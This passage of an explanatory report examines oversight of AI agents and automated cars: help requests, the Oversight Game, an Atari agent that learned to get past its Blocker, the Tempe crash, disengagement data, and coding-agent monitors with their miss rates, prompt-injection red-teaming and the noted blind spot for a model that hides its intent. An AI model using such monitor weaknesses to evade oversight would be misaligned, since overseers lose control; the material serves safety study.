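$$\text{extra chance of success} > r \times \text{extra requests},$$

where the extra requests include any that will follow later. They estimate both sides from recorded runs in which help arrived at random, and search for the price at which the expected number of requests matches the budget. A second language model then learns to copy the resulting decisions. This price does the same job as the Lagrange multiplier in the earlier budget problem.

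The agent succeeded on 30% of tasks without help, 67.5% with help at every step (7.8 times per task), and 62.5% with one well-timed request per task. There were only 40 test tasks, so the last two results differ by two tasks. Asking 2.2 times per task gave 60%, no better than asking once. Min and colleagues found that frequent help can lead the small model into situations that weren't in its training, where it produces invalid actions. The help came from another model, so the experiment doesn't include the delay of waiting for a person.

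A separate program can also make the decision. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, describe a manager that chooses which member of a team acts. It steps in only when the team gets too close to a failure. Each intervention reduces its reward, so it learns to pick members who won't need replacing soon. They tested it with simulated agents on small grids.

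### The agent that doesn't know it is wrong

The main weakness of agent-gating is that a confidently wrong agent doesn't request an override. In another MetaDrive example from the AIM experiments, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert thought an override was necessary, but the variance stayed below the threshold. Copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations can have the same gaps in what they learned and agree on the same wrong action.

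Lowering the threshold does little to fix this. Suppose an agent's warning score is high in 80 out of 100 dangerous situations and close to zero in the other 20. To catch those 20, the threshold would have to be so low that the agent asked for help at almost every step. Learning from corrections helps with dangers the human has already corrected, but not with new ones.

Hoque and colleagues also tested their trained robots with a person on call. The LazyDAgger robot failed in 9 of 20 attempts, even though help was available whenever it asked. The ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger robots each succeeded in all 20, but 20 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

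The natural safeguard is to let the human take over without being asked. If the agent asks for help in 80% of dangerous situations, the human notices 70%, and their misses are independent, then letting either one trigger the override will catch 94%. Requiring both to agree will catch only 56%.

### When both must agree

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) analyse the version in which the human and the agent must both agree to an override. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee", without either seeing the other's choice first.

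| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action runs | The action runs |
| Agent asks | The action runs | The human can replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's setup, the human can't override an agent that hasn't asked. They chose this restriction to study settings where forcing an override is impractical or impossible, and they ask when such an agent can safely be left to decide for itself.

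The answer depends on two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that the players share a quantity $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as either player's expected total reward when that player changes policy. The human's expected reward is then $\Phi$ plus a remainder $U$ that depends only on the agent's policy. The second condition is that $U$ doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, which means the human mustn't enjoy being asked for its own sake.

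Now suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one state and its expected reward $V^A$ doesn't fall. The change in the human's expected reward is

$$\Delta V^H = \Delta\Phi + \Delta U = \Delta V^A + \Delta U \ge 0,$$

so the switch can't harm the human. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a penalty $\lambda$ for each unsafe action and small costs $c_{\text{ask}}$ and $c_{\text{over}}$ for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that is good for one player is equally good for the other.

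The theorem concerns the agent's true expected reward, so it doesn't protect against an agent that wrongly believes an action is safe. The penalty also has to be large enough. Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint policy is completely safe if

$$\lambda > \frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta},$$

provided that a completely safe policy exists and every other policy has at least a probability $\eta$ of causing a violation. With costs of 0.1 each, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\eta = 1\%$, the penalty has to be above 2,000. The rarer the failures, the larger it must be.

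The main experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents that use software tools. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited to a party that starts at 8 PM. The agent has to decide which emails count as invitations and when access should end, which the user forgot to mention. Asking and overseeing each lower the score by 3 points. If both players let the agent act alone throughout, the expected score is −32, and if they ask and oversee at every step, it is about −18. They do better by coordinating only at the two risky points.

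Both players, including the one labelled "human", were copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model. Each learned separately from the shared reward. Across ten training runs, the rates of asking and overseeing at risky states both rose from about 85% to about 99%. At safe states, both rates fell from 40–50%, to an average of 4% for asking and 3% for overseeing, although in one run the agent still asked 19% of the time.

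This shows that two models can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages, but it is weak evidence about human oversight. The ten runs were the "successful" ones, and no person took part. The scenarios also made the risks fairly easy to learn. When the players failed to coordinate at a risky state, harm followed 70% to 95% of the time, and the description of the state could specify which detail was missing, as in "no end time". A real agent may get a vaguer description and go years without seeing the harm it is supposed to avoid.

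### Training a model to replace the human

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried to keep a human's judgement without taking up much of the human's time. In their Atari experiments, a person oversaw the agent for about four hours, with the game slowed down. A classifier trained on that person's decisions, called the Blocker, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The researchers chose its threshold to avoid misses, even if that meant more false alarms.

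The catastrophes were entering the forbidden zone in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An agent without an overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

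The comparison agents, which were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, never stopped causing them altogether. In Pong, the reason was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. An agent that has learned to avoid a danger may therefore still need an overseer while it continues to learn.

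Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger there because the corner looked different from the rest of the screen. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer.

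The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.002 for the early version and 0.005 with no overseer. That is a fiftyfold improvement over having no overseer, but far from the goal of no catastrophes.

To estimate the labour that harder tasks would need, they multiplied three numbers:

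$$\text{human time} = t \times \rho \times N.$$

Here $t$ is the time the person needs for each observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per such example. For Pong, the total was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. $\rho$ was this low because the agent was a beginner that kept trying the forbidden action. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that safe from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimated time was at least a year. Collecting the data to train an overseer therefore takes longer when the agent is safer.

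Several later methods each reduce one of the three numbers. ThriftyDAgger and AIM call the person only for selected states, as Saunders and colleagues had suggested to save time. Gadipudi and colleagues create artificial near-collisions, so no one has to wait for dangerous examples to occur. The biggest change is that the second model no longer has to learn from scratch. The classifier in Claude Code is a language model, so its designers can describe in words what it should block instead of collecting examples of each kind of harm from a beginner agent.

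A better second model doesn't remove the problem seen in Road Runner, because an agent that keeps training can still find situations where getting past the overseer earns more reward. Saunders and colleagues proposed bringing the human back from time to time to label the new situations the agent reaches, but this helps only if someone notices those situations before the agent learns to exploit them.

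## What does the record of automated driving show about human takeovers?

In an automated car, a safety driver takes over whenever they think it necessary, while a fallback-ready user may look away from the road until the car signals them to take over. A remote assistant works in an office, usually without watching any particular car, and responds when a car signals for help.

A safety driver who takes the wheel is overriding the software. A fallback-ready user who takes over is also overriding it, but after the car has escalated the decision.

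Most remote assistance is escalation without an override. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's remote assistants give its driverless trucks information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, and that the software acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. At Motional, when the software is uncertain, the car stops and proposes a plan, and the assistant approves it or suggests another. Approving the plan is only a check, while suggesting another is closer to an override, though the software can still reject the suggestion.

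A few remote workers can do more than advise. In its reply to the same request, Tesla said its operators may, as a last resort, drive a stopped car remotely at up to 10 mph, which is an override. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. The company told Congress it had never used the tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

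### From request to response

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from a request or a visible hazard until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

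At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres per second, so it covers about 91 metres before the average driver does anything. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 79 metres to stop.

Some conditions lengthen or shorten this considerably.

| Comparison | Change in average time | Change in distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s | +44 m |
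| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s | +40 m |
| Some request to take over, against none | −0.58 s | −19 m |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | −33 m |
| Request by sound or vibration, against a visual one only | −1.41 s | −47 m |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five studies or fewer. The effect of traffic is unclear. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer to take over when there was other traffic. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times.

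These averages depend on how much time drivers had, so they don't measure how fast people can react. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no hurry, and the longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Times also varied widely in conditions with slow averages, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little time. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

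### Rare failures and inattentive drivers

In the experiments, people took over one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. Test drivers may get far less practice. If the software needs help once in 20,000 miles and the car averages 25 mph, the driver takes over once in 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time driving.

Research in several industries has found that people also monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, and so are worse at noticing when it does. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calls this automation complacency and discusses it in its report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

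Better software can therefore bring a smaller gain in safety than its failure rate suggests. Suppose it fails once every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 95% of the failures. In a million miles, 50 get through. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, but the driver now catches only 60% of failures, 40 get through. (These numbers are invented.)

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental software was driving a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

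| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
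| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first picked up the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

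At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, and at 1.2 seconds it calculated that it no longer could. It then did nothing for one second while it rechecked the hazard. Uber had built in this delay for cases where avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

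After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the driver turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

Another fault in the design was that Uber had limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started braking at 1.2 seconds, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph with this limit, or at 20 to 25 mph with the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

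The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

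This left the safety driver as the only backup. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But that is not much time, since the average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' data took 2.72 seconds.

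Uber had further weakened the backup by reducing the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Cameras faced the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also cited the state's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

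Suppressing an alarm can be reasonable if someone else is likely to catch the real emergencies. Suppose an attentive driver would catch 90% of them. If the driver looks away a third of the time and catches none during that time, the share caught falls to 60%. The share missed rises from 10% to 40%, so suppressing an alarm does four times as much expected harm, while the benefit of avoiding false alarms stays the same. Uber could calculate how often its software braked for nothing, but to set a sensible delay it also needed to know how often its drivers were watching.

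After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

### Miles per disengagement

Since 2014, California has required companies to report disengagements that occur during tests on public roads. The California Code of Regulations required each entry to describe the circumstances and state whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement.

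Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in California from December 2024 to November 2025, the latest year with annual figures, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That was about twice the previous year's 4.5 million miles (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compared three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

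| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used these figures to argue that Nuro's technology was unproven. But the California DMV warns, with good reason, that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

Suppose two companies use identical software that would crash ten times in a million miles if nobody stepped in. Drivers at both companies prevent all ten crashes. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, which adds 90 unnecessary takeovers, while drivers at the other add ten. The first company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 50,000. A company that wants to look good therefore has a reason to discourage caution. Readers of the reports can't correct for this,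 because nobody sees what would have happened without the takeover.

Routes also differ. Sherwood News' *Waymo leads way on autonomous vehicles* points out that a company can drive easy miles in California and do its harder testing elsewhere, and that it has leeway in deciding what counts as a disengagement. Comparing a company with its own past doesn't fully solve these problems. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could mean worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers.

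The figures also exclude Waymo's commercial passenger service in California, because the state doesn't require disengagement reports for cars operating under a deployment permit.

### What California counts now

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). It dropped disengagement reporting because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had objected that they had to report routine and precautionary takeovers unrelated to safety, which could be burdensome.

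Companies running automated cars in California now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably. They also report crashes, miles driven, hard braking, and times when a driverless car becomes immobilised. The California DMV proposed to count braking as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. Under the DMV's schedule, monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

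The new takeover count should contain fewer harmless events, but companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. In Tempe, Uber's software recorded no sensor or system failure. If the driver had looked up in time and taken over, one company might have reported a malfunction, while another might have considered the takeover a sensible precaution. The braking measure requires less judgement and might have recorded the takeover, but not if the driver had steered gently around the woman.

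### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Taking the safety driver out of the car eliminates the problem of driver boredom, but it also removes the person best placed to notice a mistake that the software has missed. California's new rules require a test driver to monitor the road, the vehicle and the software, and to be ready to take over immediately. Waymo's remote assistants don't monitor its cars. They answer a request from one car, usually within seconds, and then wait for a request from another.

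Remote assistance is thus agent-gated, so it can't help when the car fails to detect a problem. The software in Tempe recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote assistant to understand the scene and reply. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that the requests aren't designed for avoiding collisions, which the car has to do by itself. Aurora likewise requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

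Some companies rely on onboard supervision more than others. In the year to November 2024, 88% of California's test miles had a safety driver. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' use of remote staff, says Motional's cars typically still had a person on board in early 2026. Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* that it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines and the rest in the United States.

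All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive remote help, and Waymo's staffing isn't enough to work out its rate. Its vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, assistants working without a pause could handle one every three miles, but requests could be far rarer if assistants spend most of their time waiting.

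Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software's performance, because the software resolves most requests before an assistant replies. That is a fair objection to publishing the number alone, but Markey had also asked how often human input changed the car's plan. With both figures, readers could tell how often requests led to corrections. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen but gives no numbers.

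Motional's letter gives a trend in the causes of its remote interactions but not in their rate. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. Those percentages fit either a large fall in the rate or no fall at all. Suppose the cars originally made ten requests per 1,000 miles, nine of them about obstacles. If other requests stayed at one, the total has fallen to just over one. If other requests rose to 9.4, the total is still ten. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, which makes the first case more likely.

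Crash rates are a more direct measure of safety than requests or takeovers. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This figure covers the whole service, including its remote assistants, so it doesn't show how well the software would do without them.

### When the advice is wrong

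Each of the seven companies told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. His office disputes this, citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The software's ability to reject human advice helps only if it can detect the error. A car can detect a cyclist in its path and reject a route that would hit them. A wrong answer is harder to reject when the software requested help because it couldn't resolve the question itself. The designers are also relying on the software to catch rare human mistakes, which is a form of automation complacency in reverse.

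Markey's office also raised concerns about delays in the connection. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's averaged 150 milliseconds to its American assistants and 250 to those overseas. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 100 milliseconds and 4 metres in 300. Such delays matter a great deal for remote driving. They matter less when a stopped car is waiting for advice, and the assistant usually takes much longer to think. It isn't known whether a delay contributed to the school bus incident.

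Senator Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). California's new rules already include licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to the state's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

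### Takeovers as training data

Companies disclose little about how they train their software on takeovers. Motional gives the clearest description, saying that a human-reviewed plan and the car's sensor data can together become training data meant to reduce future requests for human help. Approvals can be useful as well as corrections because, unlike a safety driver's silence, they show that someone responded to the plan.

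Aurora records its remote sessions and uses them to improve its product, but doesn't specify whether it trains the driving software on them. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, turns some poorly handled sessions into simulations for training its human assistants.

The reason for a takeover matters if engineers want to learn from it. In Uber's test cars, the driver had ten seconds after a takeover to label it on a tablet as "Critical", for a potentially hazardous situation, or "Autonomy", usually for odd behaviour by the software. Such a label could help engineers avoid training on a harmless takeover as if it had prevented a crash. None of the companies' letters compares software trained on takeovers with software trained without them, so we can't tell how much of their progress comes from human corrections.

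## How well do automatic monitors judge the actions of coding agents?

The makers of coding agents have published error rates for monitors, the models that check their agents' commands. A monitor replaces the person who would otherwise approve each command. Anthropic and OpenAI now use monitors partly because people approve nearly every request they receive.

### One command through auto mode

Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work on the same code.) The agent lists the branches on a shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example from its log of real incidents.

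Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, such as one that permits a particular test command. But it suspends any rule that permits a very broad class of commands, such as every Python script, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, since reads change nothing and the user can review edits through version control.

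The classifier's fast filter checks the command to delete the branches and answers only "yes" (block) or "no" (allow). After a "yes", the same model rereads the same input in a slower review and works out what the command would do. If the command runs a script that the agent has just written, for example, the classifier judges the script's contents. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action.

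The classifier blocks the deletion here because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent can then look for a safer method, but after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the user takes over the approvals. If there is no user to ask, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Previously, Claude Code ended the process.

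### What the classifier reads

The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. For example, an agent might wrongly claim that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that a file certainly belonged to the agent.

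Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file can contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate program scans these results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for, because its input didn't include their requests.

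With this design, if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from more trustworthy sources. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

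### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested both stages on real calls by its employees, real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
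| Fast filter, then slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review can only clear actions that the fast filter has flagged. It removes false alarms but can't catch harmful actions the filter missed, and it also clears some harmful actions by mistake.

If 1 call in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of blocked calls would be harmful with the fast filter alone, and about 17% with both stages.

Whether the extra misses are worth it depends on the base rate. Per 100 calls of each kind, the slower review prevents 8.1 false alarms and adds 10.4 misses. If a share $p$ of all calls is harmful, it reduces the total cost when

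$$(1-p)\times 0.081\,C > p \times 0.104\,L.$$

With $L = 50$ and $C = 1$, as before, the review pays if fewer than about 1 call in 65 is harmful. If a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it pays only if fewer than about 1 in 1,300 is. (This assumes that a block always prevents the harm.)

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

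### Did the user agree to this?

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

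Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 prompts designed to be ambiguous in this way. Each made the user's goal clear but left open which targets it covered or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because many risky actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Since all the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, 81% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work, but it suggests that the 17% depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves.

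*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested several models on 143 actions that exceeded what the user had authorised and 84 that didn't. Every model missed fewer of the unauthorised actions when it was told exactly what the user had authorised. But these descriptions of what was authorised came from the benchmark's reference answers, so they were always complete. A real user would have to write them, and might not foresee every target.

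Anthropic's current rules require similar precision. The user can't lift some blocks, such as the one on sending private data outside, but can lift others by naming the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. An approval normally covers one action. A restriction such as "don't push" lasts until the user withdraws it, although the classifier can fail to enforce it if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

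### The price of one retry

Anthropic designed auto mode so that after a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry to find another way. This reduces $C$ and therefore the threshold for an override.

Suppose a harmful action would set the work back 100 hours, a retry takes one minute, and ending the session loses two hours. If every block prevents the harm, an overseer that ends the session should act only when the risk is above 120/6,120, or about 2%. An overseer that makes the agent retry should act when the risk is above 1/6,001, or about 0.017%.

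False alarms also add up over a long session. At a rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if they occur independently. Ending the session at every alarm would stop more than half of such sessions, unless the monitor used a sequential test to limit false alarms over the whole run. Retrying instead would add less than one minute per session on average.

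The fast filter isn't good enough by itself, even though retrying a refused call takes little effort. With an 8.5% false-alarm rate, it would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless calls, and decisions would then go back to the user.

False alarms aren't independent, either. If they were, a 0.4% rate would produce three in a row about once in 16 million sets of three calls. But according to Anthropic, repeated refusals for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the user's company. Retrying doesn't help then, but the user can add the server to a list of trusted destinations. Retries are also disruptive unless the agent recovers well from the refusal. The agents in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments often didn't recover well, which is why interrupting them did so much harm.

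### Red-teaming

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

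Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real work. Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate with these results, so the lower miss rate may have come with more false alarms.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists several questions that the exercise raised for designers of monitors, including whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or later, when someone runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops many changes that would never do harm, but blocking late leaves fewer chances to catch the harmful ones. Auto mode compromises on some changes that could leak secrets. The agent can write them in a project file, but the classifier blocks attempts to record them in the project's history or send them to a server.

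Anthropic also reports that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did, but its comparison from real work is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model grader found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves, so riskier work may be more common in the manual sessions. This could explain some of the gap.

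### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex wants to do something outside the sandbox, a second model, the reviewer, can decide whether to allow it instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the results inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

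The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer rated most of the additional misses as too minor to block, and that they often agreed with it. It also caught 96.1% of the harmful runs in the MonitoringBench benchmark.

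OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things, so we can't conclude from these figures that OpenAI's monitor misses fewer harmful actions than Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the monitor checks | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the monitor reads | User's messages and tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results |
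| Refusals in ordinary work | 0.4% of harmless calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Misses on overreach | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The seven refusals are about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. Some of the refusals may have been correct, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% counts only false alarms. The harmful examples also differ, and artificial cases of overreach may be easier to recognise than real ones.

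The MonitoringBench figure uses another unit, the run, and counts a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. If a run contains five harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch about 97% of such runs while missing, on average, half of the harmful actions. That is good enough if the harm requires all five actions, but not if the first one deletes a database.

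The limits on refusals also work differently in long sessions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would reach 20 false alarms after about 5,000 harmless calls. OpenAI's limit covers only recent reviews, so occasional false alarms don't accumulate.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Giving it tool results should help with questions such as where a job number came from, but those results may include text written by an attacker. Neither company has published a test that isolates how giving the reviewer tool results affects both kinds of error.

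Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its own auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on the same tasks, trying 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 succeeded with Auto-review and 137 without it, so Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 70%. We can't tell how much auto mode helped, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

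Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

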